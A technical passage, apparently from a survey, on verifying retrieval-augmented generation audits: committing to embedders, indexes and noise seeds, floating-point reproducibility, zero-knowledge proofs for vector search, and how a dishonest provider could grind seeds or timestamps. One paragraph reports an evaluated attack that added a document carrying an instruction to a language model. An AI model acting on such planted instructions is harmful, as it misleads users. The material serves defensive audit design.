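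The first row lists "all weights" because a very small edit can undo a certified property. In the Oxford study *MPC-Friendly Commitments for Publicly Verifiable Covert Security*, Agrawal, Bell and colleagues consider a service provider that commits to a model a regulator has certified as fair. They took models trained under a fairness constraint, tried changing each weight in turn, and kept the one change that raised accuracy most. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting parole violations, accuracy rose from 55.9% to 65.0%, and the measure of fairness fell from 0.369 to 0.073. On two other datasets, accuracy rose by 1.6 and 3.0 points and fairness again fell.

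Their unusual fairness criterion requires the disadvantaged group to receive better average outcomes than the privileged group by a set margin, so shrinking that gap towards zero counts as less fair. Someone who wanted equal outcomes would prefer the edited model. The experiment also used simple classifiers rather than embedders. But it shows that one weight can matter, and Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a check has to cover the entire model, as a hash of the full file does.

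### Why an honest provider can fail an exact check

The commitment fixes a model, but the verifier must also confirm that this model processed the queries. If the provider shares the model and the queries, the verifier can recompute the vectors and compare them with the provider's, but the two sets may not match even if the provider is honest.

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every step, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. In 32-bit arithmetic, (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1, but 100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) equals 0, because rounding removes the 1. An embedder performs millions of additions for each text, and their order depends on the processor, the software and how many texts the machine handles at once.

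*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) reports that every set of embeddings changed when the same software, with the same settings, ran on an Nvidia H100 instead of an RTX PRO 6000. The retrieved passages and prompts changed for 126 of 776 items, although some of those changes came from the text-recognition step, which read 10 of 43 scanned documents differently. Eleven days later, a second H100 machine reproduced the first H100's results exactly. The differences were therefore repeatable and could have been predicted from a commitment that named the GPU model.

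A verifier could instead accept any vector that is close enough to its own. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Signed but Steerable*, worked out how much this concedes to a publisher who chooses the vectors dishonestly. Closeness is usually measured by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Let $\theta_g$ be the angle between a query and the correct document, and $\theta_c$ the angle between the query and the nearest other document. If the verifier accepts any cosine of at least $\tau$, the publisher can turn the other document's vector towards the query by up to $\arccos\tau$. It takes first place when

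$$\theta_c-\theta_g<\arccos\tau .$$

A cosine tolerance of 0.998 lets the publisher rotate an embedding by up to 3.6 degrees. If the correct document is 40 degrees from the query and the next closest is 43, the publisher can move the second document to 39.4 degrees and so rank it first.

Across five document collections and two embedders, such narrow margins meant that a tolerance just wide enough for floating-point noise exposed up to 5.5% of the queries that the correct document would otherwise have won. Most of these cases involved duplicate documents, and without exact duplicates the figure was at most 1.2%. When one side used INT8, which stores numbers as 8-bit integers, a tolerance wide enough for the honest difference between INT8 and ordinary floating-point vectors exposed 98–100% of queries.

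Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the same with a small AI accelerator, the Hailo-8L. Vectors computed honestly on this chip differed so much from floating-point ones that the verifier would have to accept a cosine as low as 0.784, or an angle of about 38 degrees. In an attack that stayed within this limit, a language model's share of correct answers fell from 75% to 35%. The attack also added a document containing an instruction to the model, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of reordering the original documents alone.

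These figures are for document vectors. In Burnat's audit, the embedder computes the query vectors during the window, and a tolerance there could leave even more room to change the results. Turning the query by some angle can move it closer to one document while moving it further from another, so a result is certain to survive only if its margin is at least twice the permitted angle.

Exact comparison avoids this if both sides can reproduce the same bits. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis got identical vectors from the Hailo-8L across repeated runs, three batch sizes and a restart, though they tested only one chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents GPU routines for a model's linear layers (its large matrix multiplications) that gave identical bits on three generations of Nvidia hardware. A verifier could also rent the same GPU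 model as the provider and copy the provider's settings.

### Proving the computation without showing the model

Burnat's provider proves claim A1, embedder consistency, in zero knowledge for every query, without handing over the embedder. The claim is that the provider knows a model matching $C_{\mathrm{emb}}$ and that this model produced the query vector used for the search. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) does something similar for language models, with a layer-by-layer proof that the committed weights produce the claimed score on the auditor's test set.

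*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing proof systems for language models require integer arithmetic, which is inefficient on modern GPUs. If a provider serves customers in floating point but proves an integer version, rounding means the proof covers a slightly different model from the one customers use. To avoid this, the provider would have to commit to the integer version and serve it to customers too.

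Burnat is inconsistent about whether the verifier sees the embedder. In the protocol, the embedder is a private witness, an input that the provider uses in the proof but does not reveal. Yet the soundness proof in the appendix relies on "Opening $C_{\mathrm{emb}}$ at audit close", which would give the model to the verifier. The collusion detector, as described, also requires the verifier to have the model, because the verifier recomputes the groups of similar queries in the embedder's vector space. This matters only if the embedder is proprietary, since the provider would then have to disclose the model that the protocol is supposed to keep secret.

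Opening the commitment seems unnecessary for A1. The proof systems that Burnat suggests, Groth16 and PLONK, guarantee that a successful prover knows the hidden input. Since the commitment is binding, that input must be the committed model. Burnat explains at length why the provider must never open the seed, but does not discuss the embedder in the same way.

The paper's estimates of the computation needed for a proof also leave out the embedder. They cover the circuit that adds noise to the scores and selects the documents. The computation depends on the number of constraints, the elementary arithmetic checks that make up the proof. For an index of 1,000 documents, Burnat's whole circuit has 98,000 constraints, while bge-small-en-v1.5 has about 33 million weights.

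Embedding a 20-token query takes this model roughly 400 million multiplications. At one constraint per multiplication and Burnat's assumed microsecond per constraint, the proof would take about seven minutes, compared with 9 seconds for retrieval from 100,000 documents. Proof methods designed for neural networks should be much faster, but *TensorCommitments* (2026) still puts proofs for large language models at minutes per query.

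The provider must also prove that the weights hash to $C_{\mathrm{emb}}$. Agrawal and colleagues put SHA-3 at about 35 AND gates (elementary logical operations) per bit of input, and SHA-256 is of the same order. The weights are about a billion bits, so at one constraint per gate, proving the hash alone would take around ten hours. The provider could prove once that a second commitment, better suited to proofs, contains the same weights, and then use that commitment for every query. Burnat does not describe such a step.

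Trusted hardware is much faster. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that runs a program out of the owner's reach and signs a statement identifying the program. Guo and colleagues cite an overhead of about 20% on an H100, but only certain Nvidia GPUs offer the feature. For an embedder, an ordinary processor with a sealed area may be enough. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured 14.3 milliseconds per passage for a small embedder on the four cores of a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer. A verifier who relies on trusted hardware has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of the seal.

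### Spot checks

A provider that answers millions of queries could prove just a few of its answers, chosen at random. The two most detailed designs of this kind are for language models, not embedders, and both are meant to catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model.

In IMMACULATE, the provider commits to the full-precision model in advance. For each answer, it also commits to the logits, the scores from which the model chose each token. The auditor poses as an ordinary customer, receives an answer, and only then reveals its identity and demands a proof. The proof shows how far the committed logits are from those the full-precision model would have given for the same tokens. Honest rounding produces small distances but rarely large ones. For Llama 3 70B, the distance exceeded 0.1 for 0.017% of tokens in honest use, 1.7% with a coarser 8-bit format, and 11% with an 8-billion-parameter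 model in its place.

The thresholds are strict to protect honest providers. Guo and colleagues estimated a false-alarm rate of at most 1 in 100,000, which they extrapolated with a statistical model of rare events because they had too few honest requests to observe it. At those thresholds, auditing one answer exposed a substituted model 42–99% of the time and the coarser format 1.3–10.3% of the time. Even a low detection rate is enough if the provider cheats often. If it cheats on a tenth of requests and an audit catches a bad answer 1% of the time, each audit has a 0.1% chance of catching the provider, and 3,000 audits would all miss only about 5% of the time.

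IMMACULATE reduced the provider's throughput by 0.3–1.0%, and an audited request took 400–900 times as long as a normal one. Guo and colleagues say the method needs no trusted hardware, but their prototype ran the verification inside a sealed area of an Intel processor. Using zero-knowledge proofs instead would require considerably more computation for each audit.

In *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026), the provider commits to a trace of the model's internal activity. At one published layer, a sparse autoencoder converts the activity at each token into features. The provider records the 32 strongest for each token and publishes a Merkle root of the records with its answer. The verifier then opens random positions and compares them with reference values for the advertised model.

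Liu tested 17 substitutes, some of them trained to imitate the real model's features, and the method rejected all of them. It raised no false alarms in 112 honest trials, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 2.6%. The overhead was at most 2.1% when the provider processed 32 requests together, but 18.5% for single requests. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters.

Liu also measured the effect of committing early. In an older scheme, SVIP, the verifier asks for evidence after the answer, so a provider can serve customers from the cheap model and answer the verifier from the real one. All 11 substitutes in this comparison passed under SVIP and failed when the provider had to commit first. A provider can still run both models on every request, send the customer the cheap model's answer and commit to the real model's trace. On Liu's system this took 97% as long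 as honest service, so it saves almost nothing.

That deterrent works only against a provider that cheats to save money. A RAG provider in a privacy audit wants a favourable verdict and may be willing to pay for a second embedder to get it. It may also need to cheat on only a few sensitive queries, whereas Guo and colleagues assume cheating on at least 10% of queries. The measurements also don't carry over directly, because an embedder chooses no tokens and has no logits of the kind IMMACULATE compares. The random selection would work just as well, and comparing vectors is simpler than comparing token choices, but nobody has published detection rates for embedders under either scheme.

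CommitLLM, from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, is a similar design for language models with public weights. It adds 12–14% to the provider's work, and a client can check Llama 70B's output on an ordinary processor in 1.3 milliseconds per token.

### Embedders behind an API

Many services get their embeddings from another company's API, so they have no weights to hash. They can commit to the API model's name and version, but the API's operator could change the model behind that name without telling anyone.

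Output tests alone are weak evidence of what runs behind an API. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several on language models in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*. Text classifiers used to tell a model from its compressed versions were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A statistical comparison of outputs did better on large models, but lost nearly all its power when the operator used a substitute model for only 20% of requests. Token probabilities gave stronger evidence where the API supplied them.

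An embedding API returns hundreds of numbers for each text, which gives the verifier more data to compare. The verifier could embed a secret set of test texts before the window, publish a salted commitment to the texts and their vectors, and repeat the requests during and after the window. A shift larger than normal rounding would indicate a new model. The test texts should resemble ordinary queries, since Cai and colleagues warn that an operator can recognise known test questions and send only those to the genuine model. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) covers fingerprinting the retrievers inside black-box systems, which might help the verifier identify the model initially.

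Such tests check only the API's operator, so the RAG provider could still alter a vector after receiving it. To prevent this, the operator would have to sign each pair of text and vector, and the provider would have to prove that it searched with the signed vector. If the operator also published a hash of the model's weights and proved that it computed the vectors with them, the audit would regain the equivalent of claim A1, but only with the cooperation of a company that is not under audit.

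## Committing to the retrieval index

A provider that uses the committed embedder can still change the results by searching a different set of documents. In Burnat's audit, the provider also publishes an index commitment, $C_{\mathrm{idx}}$, before the window opens. It consists of one Merkle root for each tenant, computed over the hashes of that tenant's document vectors.

Suppose a tenant has eight documents with vectors $v_1$ to $v_8$, and document 4 is a complaint about a manager. The tree has one more level than in the earlier four-vector example, so to show that $v_3$ is in the index, the provider supplies $v_3$ and three sibling hashes instead of two: $h_4$, which covers the complaint, $h_{12}$, which covers documents 1 and 2, and $h_{5678}$, which covers documents 5 to 8. For 100,000 documents, the provider pads the tree to 131,072 leaves, so each opening includes 17 sibling hashes,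 which together take up about a third as much space as one 384-number vector.

The leaves contain only vectors, so a provider could later attach a different text to a committed vector without changing the root. Adding a hash of the text to each leaf would prevent this. Burnat's claim A1 covers only the query's vector, and no other claim in the protocol establishes that the stored vectors came from the committed embedder or that they have length 1, as the noise level assumes.

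### Two claims about every answer

The provider proves two claims against these roots for every query. Claim A3 is that the K returned documents have the largest noisy scores of all the vectors under the tenant's root. Claim A4 is that every vector opened in the proof comes from the index of the tenant whose account sent the query.

Separate roots make A4 easy to check, because the opening of another tenant's document leads to a different root. But none of the five commitments lists which accounts belong to which tenant. The provider writes the tenant's name in each query record, so it could assign an outsider's account to the wrong tenant and still satisfy A4.

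A3 is harder to prove, because it also concerns documents that the service did not return. Suppose K is 2 and a query produces these noisy scores:

| Document | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (complaint) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy score | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The correct answer is documents 4 and 3. A provider that wants to keep the complaint, document 4, out of the results could state the complaint's score as 0.20 and return documents 3 and 6. A proof that opens only the returned documents would correctly establish that both are in the index and that their scores are 0.71 and 0.64, but it would miss the false score because it never opens document 4.

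Burnat calls this the score-substitution gap. The provider could close it by recomputing every score inside the proof, which Burnat estimates would take 86 million constraints and 86 seconds for 100,000 documents. With less computation, the provider could instead commit to the whole list of scores and then prove them all together with a sumcheck, a standard technique for verifying a long sum with little computation.

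The idea behind it is a random weighted sum. Let $s_i$ be the score that the provider claims for document $i$ before noise. Once the provider has committed to all the scores, the proof system picks a random number $r$, usually by hashing that commitment, and checks that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\,i-1}s_i=\Big\langle q,\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} r^{\,i-1}v_i\Big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which is how the service scores a document. If every $s_i$ is correct, the two sides are equal. If the provider has changed only the complaint's score, the left side is off by the change times $r^3$, and the check fails for every $r$ except 0. If the provider has changed several scores, the errors cancel for fewer than $N$ values of $r$. Common implementations of Groth16 choose $r$ from about $2^{254}$ values, so with 100,000 documents the chance that false scores pass the check is around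 $2^{-237}$.

With this method, Burnat estimates 8.8 million constraints and about 9 seconds per query for 100,000 documents, or 88 seconds for a million. The verifier takes about 8 milliseconds to check each proof.

These estimates are hard to reconcile with a Merkle tree. The right side of the equation contains a weighted sum of all the committed vectors, and checking that sum against a Merkle root requires hashing every vector again inside the proof. At the 35 constraints per bit used above for the embedder's weights, this hashing would take around twelve hours for 100,000 documents. Hashing a single vector with SHA-256 would take more constraints than Burnat's complete circuit for 1,000 documents.

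The provider would instead need a polynomial commitment, which lets it prove a weighted sum of the committed numbers directly. Burnat's formula allows this because it doesn't specify the type of vector commitment, but the paper's only example is a Merkle tree.

### Committing to the search structure

A3 describes an exhaustive search, which scores every document. Large services usually run an approximate search. They group similar vectors into clusters or link them in a graph, so each query searches only a small part of the collection. The answer depends on the clusters or links as well as the vectors, so two honest providers with identical documents can return different results.

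Burnat's index commitment covers the vectors but not the search structure. This is enough for an exhaustive search, but Burnat's experiment on a million passages used HNSW, a common graph index that sometimes misses one of the best documents. For queries where this happens, an honest provider could not prove A3.

A graph index can also violate the privacy bound's assumption that adding one document affects only that document's score. The new document changes the graph's links, which can change which other documents the search reaches.

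A provider can commit to the index's structure by including it in the leaves of a Merkle tree. *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tree in which each leaf is the hash of a document's identifier, its list of neighbours in the graph and its vector. The data's owner, who has outsourced searching to an untrusted cloud company, commits by signing the root along with the identifier of the document where every search begins. In the paper's example, a search of a 12-document graph visits seven documents. The cloud company sends the client those seven leaves and four sibling hashes, and the client repeats the search to check that it gets the same answer.

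These openings reveal the raw vectors. For vectors of 3,072 numbers, the evidence for one query was 77.6 megabytes, 93% of which was vectors. Zhou and colleagues replace the vectors with short commitments and a single combined proof of the distances, which cut data transfer time by up to 99.2%. In a RAG audit, secrecy matters much more than bandwidth, because a verifier who received plain openings for enough queries would obtain most of the index.

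### V3DB: a proof for clustered search

In *V3DB*, Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built and measured a system that proves an approximate search was run correctly without revealing the index. The provider publishes a commitment to each version of the index, answers queries normally, and produces a proof only when someone challenges an answer.

V3DB uses a clustered, compressed index known as IVF-PQ. The provider sorts the vectors into clusters, called lists, each with an average vector called its centroid. To compress a vector, the provider subtracts its list's centroid, cuts the remainder into blocks, and replaces each block with the number of the most similar entry in a codebook. With 8 blocks and 256 entries per codebook, each vector shrinks to 8 bytes.

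The circuit for a zero-knowledge proof must have the same size for every query, but ordinary lists vary in length. Qiu and colleagues therefore set a maximum length, move vectors from overfull lists to the nearest ones with room, and pad every list to the maximum. A flag marks each slot as real or empty. For a million image descriptors, fewer than 10,000 vectors had to move.

The commitment consists of a Merkle root over the lists and a single hash of the codebooks. Each slot's hash covers its position, flag, compressed vector and payload (the item that the search returns), and the slot hashes in each list form a small tree. The provider hashes the root of each list's tree together with the list's centroid, and these hashes are the leaves of the top tree. Without the codebook hash, the provider could change every score by editing a codebook, even with all the compressed vectors unchanged.

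A search then has five steps:

1. Compute the distance from the query to every centroid.
2. Select the lists with the nearest centroids.
3. For each selected list, tabulate the distances between the blocks of the query and all the codebook entries.
4. Add up the table entries for each slot to get an approximate distance, giving empty slots a distance larger than any real one.
5. Return the payloads of the K nearest slots.

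Sorting inside a proof takes a lot of computation, so the provider sorts outside it. It then proves that the sorted list has the same entries as the original, that the first K are in order, and that none of the rest is nearer than the K-th. The provider uses a similar comparison to prove that the distances in step 4 came from the tables in step 3.

The proof shows that the returned list is exactly what these five steps produce for the given query vector on the committed index. It does not reveal the documents or which lists the search visited. It also does not cover the embedder that made the query vector, and the search adds no privacy noise, so V3DB alone could not establish Burnat's claim A3.

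On a server with 256 processor cores, each proof for a small index of 8,192 slots took 0.8 seconds and used 11 gibibytes of memory. For the largest index in the main comparison, which had 65,536 slots and vectors of 256 numbers, a proof took 24 seconds and used 447 gibibytes, and the verifier checked it in 11 milliseconds. A simpler design that sorted inside the proof took 527 seconds and used 747 gibibytes for the same index.

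The changes made for the proof hardly affected the quality of the results. On the million image descriptors, the search ranked the true nearest vector first for 50.4% of queries, compared with 50.3% for an ordinary IVF-PQ index. Settings chosen to reduce the proving work lowered this to 44.7% and cut the proving time from 29 to 6.4 seconds. The compression itself lowers accuracy more, since even the better settings miss the nearest vector for about half of queries. On a second image collection, whose vectors have 960 numbers, those settings found it for only 19% of queries.

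V3DB's measurements also cast doubt on Burnat's 9-second estimate, which rests on an unmeasured assumption of one microsecond per constraint. V3DB's 24-second proof had about 916,000 gates, or 26 microseconds per gate. At that rate, Burnat's 8.8 million constraints would take nearly four minutes, though the true time could be much lower because one gate in V3DB's proof system can do the work of several constraints.

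### Graph indexes

Qiu and colleagues avoided graph indexes such as HNSW because they expected proofs for them to require much more computation. Within six months, Avramov, Lycklama and colleagues had generated proofs for HNSW searches faster and with better results (*Atlas*, 2026).

HNSW links each vector to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers, with few vectors at the top and all of them at the bottom. A search starts at a fixed point in the top layer and repeatedly moves to the neighbour closest to the query. When no neighbour is closer than the current vector, it drops a layer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a short list of the best candidates and explores their neighbours until none of them improves the list.

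In Atlas, the provider commits to a table of vectors and two tables of links. For each query, it proves that every link and vector used in the search is in those tables, that the distances are correct, and that the search always moved to the nearest candidate. Checking entries against the tables would normally take longer for a larger index, but Avramov and colleagues have the provider do the slow part once, when it builds the index. They also fix the number of steps, so searches that need more steps end early. When the limits were high enough for 95% of searches to finish, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on collections of whole-number vectors.

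| Design | Search method | Vectors | Numbers per vector | Nearest vector ranked first | Proving time per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnat | Exhaustive, with noise | 100,000 | 384 | Always, before noise | 9 s (modelled) |
| Burnat | Exhaustive, with noise | 1 million | 384 | Always, before noise | 88 s (modelled) |
| Qiu and colleagues | Compressed clusters | 1 million | 128 | 45% | 6.4 s |
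| Qiu and colleagues | Compressed clusters | 1 million | 960 | 15% | 13.4 s |
| Avramov and colleagues | HNSW | 1 million | 128 | Over 90% | 0.8 s |
| Avramov and colleagues | HNSW | 100 million | 128 | Over 90% | 2.0 s |
| Avramov and colleagues | HNSW | 1 million | 960 | Over 90% | 36.7 s |

The figures for 128-number vectors make Atlas look slightly better than it would with most text embedders, which produce longer vectors. In a complete RAG system with an ordinary text embedder, a proof took 13.3 seconds at the most accurate settings. Shortening the vectors to 128 numbers reduced this to 4.3 seconds but lowered the answers' F1 score by 3.5 to 6.1 points. Atlas adds no noise either.

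*zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also proves HNSW searches, but according to Avramov and colleagues its proofs reveal how many steps the search took in each layer. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a proof system for clustered search without the compression.

All of these proofs are relative to the committed structure, whatever its quality. If no links lead to the complaint, no search will reach it, even though its vector is in the table. Avramov and colleagues treat the graph's quality as a separate property that the provider could prove with existing techniques.

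### Insertion order and build seeds

HNSW adds vectors to the graph one at a time and links each to neighbours already in it. It also assigns each vector's highest layer at random. A different insertion order or random seed therefore gives a different graph, and sometimes different search results.

*ContextNest* (2026) reports the largest effect. The researchers repeatedly rebuilt an HNSW index of 1,060 documents in shuffled order, using the same embedder as Burnat, and the results changed for 40 of 50 queries. They had set the search to keep only four candidates, compared with 128 in Burnat's experiment, which made the search unusually sensitive to small changes in the graph.

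Under more ordinary conditions, the effect is smaller. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* reports that an identical rebuild of the default vector index in the search engine Elasticsearch changed the results of 3 out of 33 queries. The widely used library hnswlib gave repeatable results at its default search depth only if a single thread added the documents in a fixed order. Wang and Tallent, however, found perfect agreement across five runs of every index they tried, including HNSW. Because they held the settings constant, their result shows that a controlled build can be repeated, but it does not show that the order in which documents are added is irrelevant.

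Insertion order can also affect search accuracy. In *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026), shuffling the vectors before building the graph raised accuracy by an average of 1.98 percentage points on a collection whose file had a meaningful order, and by 0.12 on one whose file did not. *The Impacts of Data, Ordering, and Intrinsic Dimensionality on Recall* (2024) warns of this effect in services where new kinds of content arrive over time, such as new product categories in a shop.

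For an audit, committing to the finished graph is safer than committing to the vectors and a build procedure. The verifier then doesn't have to reproduce the build, and an honest provider can't fail because two threads finished in a different order. But the provider can still build many graphs in private and commit to the one it likes best. To limit that, someone else would have to choose the insertion order and build seed, and the commitment would have to cover them too.

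### Collections that change

Burnat's roots stay fixed for the whole audit window. A document a tenant uploads on the second day cannot appear in an audited answer until the next window, and a document the tenant deletes remains under the root. Adding a document also invalidates the embedder commitment, because that hash includes the number of documents each tenant has. Few companies would accept a frozen index for a month, so the audit would need short windows or several versions of the index.

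In Qiu and colleagues' system, the provider publishes a new commitment after each update, and every proof identifies the version it refers to. The provider can still answer from a stale version. If the complaint first appears in version 8, the provider can search version 7 and supply a valid proof that the complaint was not among the results. The proof system can't detect this, and Qiu and colleagues leave it to the surrounding application to establish which version is current, for example through signed bulletins or a public log. The verifier also needs the time of each query to check which version should have answered it.

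More frequent versions make stale answers less likely but take more computation to produce. Changing one entry in a Merkle tree of 100,000 documents requires recomputing only the 17 hashes above it, but rebuilding the search structure takes much longer. For the million vectors of 960 numbers, V3DB's more accurate index took 76 minutes to build because the provider had to move so many vectors between lists. An ordinary index took under six minutes, and V3DB's less compute-intensive settings took about five.

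### What the hashes reveal

Burnat's leaves are unsalted hashes of the document vectors. Anyone who has the text of the complaint and sees the leaves can embed the text, hash the vector and look for a match. A match proves that the complaint is in the index, which is the harm the audit is meant to measure. The attacker doesn't have to send any queries, and the noise gives no protection.

The attacker needs the exact wording and must reproduce the vector bit for bit, which can fail on different hardware. But many services use public embedders, and a colleague who received a copy of the complaint would have that wording.

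Plain openings expose these hashes. In the tree of eight documents, the opening for $v_3$ includes $h_4$, the hash of the complaint. Each opening reveals one neighbouring leaf hash, and the other sibling hashes cover larger groups of documents. A verifier who checks thousands of answers would collect a large share of the leaf hashes.

A zero-knowledge opening avoids this because the provider checks the path to the root inside the proof, so the verifier sees neither the vector nor the siblings. V3DB works this way. Burnat also puts the openings in the zero-knowledge proof, but lists checking them among the verifier's tasks. The leaves stay hidden only if that check is part of the proof. An implementation that attached the openings in plain form would leak the leaves.

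The published root can reveal whether the index contains a document, even if the openings are zero-knowledge. Someone who knows seven of the eight documents and their order can put the complaint in the remaining place, compute the root, and check whether it matches the published one. Few attackers know that much about a large index, but differential privacy is supposed to hold even against those who know every other document. Burnat applies this strict standard to the random seed, which the provider never reveals, and by the same standard an unsalted root breaks the differential privacy guarantee.

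Adding a separate salt to each leaf prevents an attacker from computing the root or testing a leaf, even with the full text of every document. Including the salts makes the proofs only slightly larger.

Salts do not hide the number of documents, which Burnat's verifier learns for each tenant. Adding the complaint to an index raises its count by one, so an attacker who knows all the other documents can tell from the count whether the complaint is there. If the provider publishes a new version every day, the counts also show which day a tenant added a document. V3DB's padding would hide these counts as a side effect, because only the total number of slots is public and the flags that mark the empty ones stay hidden.

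## Committing to the random seed

Audits use random seeds for two purposes. A noise seed, like the one Burnat's provider commits to, produces the noise that hides individual documents, so the provider must keep it secret even after the audit. A sampling seed selects the records or test cases that the verifier inspects. Nobody should be able to predict the sampling seed before the provider has made its commitments, but it should be public afterwards so that anyone can check the selection.

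### From the seed to the noise

Before the audit window $W$ opens, the provider draws a string $s_W$ of at least 256 random bits and publishes its hash:

$$C_{\mathrm{seed}}=H(s_W).$$

For each query $q$ from an account $a$, the provider writes a short public record, $\mathrm{rec}_q=(a,\,t(a),\,H(q),\,\mathrm{ts})$. It holds the account, its tenant, a hash of the query and a timestamp. The seed and this record determine the noise:

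$$z_q=\mathrm{DGS}\big(H(s_W\,\|\,\mathrm{rec}_q);\,\sigma\big).$$

DGS is a discrete Gaussian sampler, a fixed procedure that turns a string of bits into noise with a bell-shaped distribution and standard deviation $\sigma$. It produces one value for each document in the tenant's index, and the same seed and record always give the same noise. For every query, the provider proves claim A2, that it knows a string that hashes to $C_{\mathrm{seed}}$ and that it added the noise this formula gives.

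The record must differ between queries. If two different queries received the same noise, an attacker who saw both sets of noisy scores could subtract one from the other to cancel the noise. The hash of the query prevents this. The timestamp gives an account fresh noise even when it repeats a query, as Burnat assumes in deriving the leakage bound.

Claim A2 probably takes more computation to prove than Burnat estimates. The estimate of 8.8 million constraints for 100,000 documents allows 88 constraints per document, including those for the noise. In Burnat's main experiment, with 10,000 queries per account and $\varepsilon=1$, the noise formula gives a $\sigma$ of about 3,600. Each noise value then needs at least 14 random bits, so one SHA-256 output covers at most 18 documents. At the 35 constraints per bit used earlier for hashing, generating the random bits alone would take about 100 million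 constraints. A hash function designed for proofs would need far fewer.

### Why the provider never opens the seed

Burnat rejects having the provider open $C_{\mathrm{seed}}$ when the window closes. Opening it would let the verifier check the noise by recomputing every value, but it would also let the verifier subtract the noise and recover the true scores. For example, if a document's noisy score is 812.4 and the seed gives a noise value of 811.6, the true score is 0.8.

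The ledger stores only a hash of the returned documents, so the verifier would first have to obtain the noisy scores. But revealing the seed undermines differential privacy even without them. Differential privacy limits how much the probability of an answer can change when one document changes, and those probabilities come entirely from the noise. To someone who knows the seed, each index has only one possible answer to a given query. If two neighbouring indexes produce different answers, that person can tell them apart with certainty.

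Kroll and colleagues advise recording the seed so that others can replay the run. This suits a visa lottery, where the random numbers only have to be fair, but not a private search service, where secrets also depend on them.

*Verifiable Differential Privacy* (Biswas and Cormode, 2022) describes the same dilemma for published statistics. In its example, an organiser polls people on pizza toppings and adds noise to the totals to protect the voters' privacy. A dishonest organiser can skew the result towards pineapple and blame the noise. Revealing the noise would expose the fraud, but it would also remove the voters' protection.

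Burnat avoids the dilemma with the zero-knowledge proof of claim A2, which the verifier can check without seeing the seed or the noise.

### A fixed seed need not be random

Burnat's protocol requires the provider to draw the seed uniformly at random but has no step for checking this. The hash of a carefully chosen seed looks like any other hash, so $C_{\mathrm{seed}}$ proves only that the provider fixed the seed before the window.

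An honest provider with a faulty random number generator might produce a predictable seed. Since $C_{\mathrm{seed}}$ has no salt, an attacker could hash likely seeds until one matched, and then compute all the noise. Even a 256-bit seed can be guessed this way if the generator can produce only a few million different strings.

A dishonest provider can grind, which means trying many seeds in private and committing to the one with the best outcome. To do this, it needs to know some of the coming queries, including the account and the exact wording. It could predict automated searches that run every morning, or test queries that a verifier reuses. It doesn't have to predict the timestamp, because it writes that itself.

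A provider could gain a lot by choosing the seed. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so noise with a standard deviation of 3,600 almost entirely determines which documents rank highest. In an index of 1,000 documents, any particular document then has a 5 in 1,000 chance of reaching the top five. A provider that wants a certain document in the results of one predicted query therefore has to try about 200 seeds on average.

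The same seed applies to every query in the window, so each additional query a provider wants to rig multiplies the number of seeds it must try by 200. Rigging three queries requires trying 8 million seeds on average, and rigging five requires 320 billion. A provider can therefore rig a few predictable queries by grinding through seeds, but not its ordinary traffic.

Burnat argues in the security proof that committing before the window rules out later seed selection, and that the noise is therefore statistically close to a true Gaussian. Committing early does rule out later selection, but the claim about the noise follows only if the provider drew the seed at random. Even then, "statistically close" is too strong, because a 256-bit hash has only $2^{256}$ possible values, while the noise for 1,000 documents should have at least $2^{13{,}000}$ likely combinations. One can say at most that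 nobody with realistic computing power could tell the difference. Biswas and Cormode prove that some limit of this kind is unavoidable, because no verifiable scheme can be secure against both a provider and a verifier with unlimited computing power.

### Choosing a convenient timestamp

The provider can choose its noise much more easily through the timestamp, because it writes the timestamp after seeing the query. This is an inference from the published formula, not a reported attack.

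Each timestamp gives a new set of noise values. The provider can compute the results for successive milliseconds, starting with the present one, record whichever timestamp suits it, and then prove claim A2 truthfully. In the example with 1,000 documents, it needs to try 200 timestamps on average to get a chosen document into the top five, and trying all 1,000 milliseconds in one second gives it a 99.3% chance of success. It can choose a timestamp separately for each query, so the work does not multiply across queries as it does with seeds.

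Larger indexes make this harder. With 100,000 documents, the provider would have to try 20,000 timestamps on average and compute two billion noise values per query. It could probably do that for a few sensitive queries, but not for all its traffic.

A provider might choose the timestamp just to please its customers. With honestly drawn noise at this level, the search returns practically random documents. Picking a timestamp that lets the best match through makes the results useful, but it also makes them depend again on the true scores, which the noise was supposed to hide.

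The proofs do not detect this, because the answer is computed correctly for each timestamp. *VDDP* (2025) points out that ordinary soundness is not enough for randomised privacy mechanisms, since they have many valid outputs. *Robust, Lightweight Locally Differentially Private Histogram Estimation* (Sun, Imola and He, 2026) proves a version of this for surveys in which each participant adds noise to their own answer. A participant who sees the noisy answer before sending it can redraw the noise until the answer is favourable and still supply a valid proof.

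The signed receipt that Burnat's provider gives the customer contains the account, hashes of the query and the results, the position in the ledger, and the ledger's current root, but not the timestamp. The root covers the ledger entry, including its timestamp, so the provider can't change the timestamp after issuing the receipt, but it can choose it beforehand. If the receipt showed the timestamp, customers could notice a clock that was minutes off, but not one that was off by 200 milliseconds. The provider doesn't even need to falsify the time, because it can delay its answer until a favourable millisecond.

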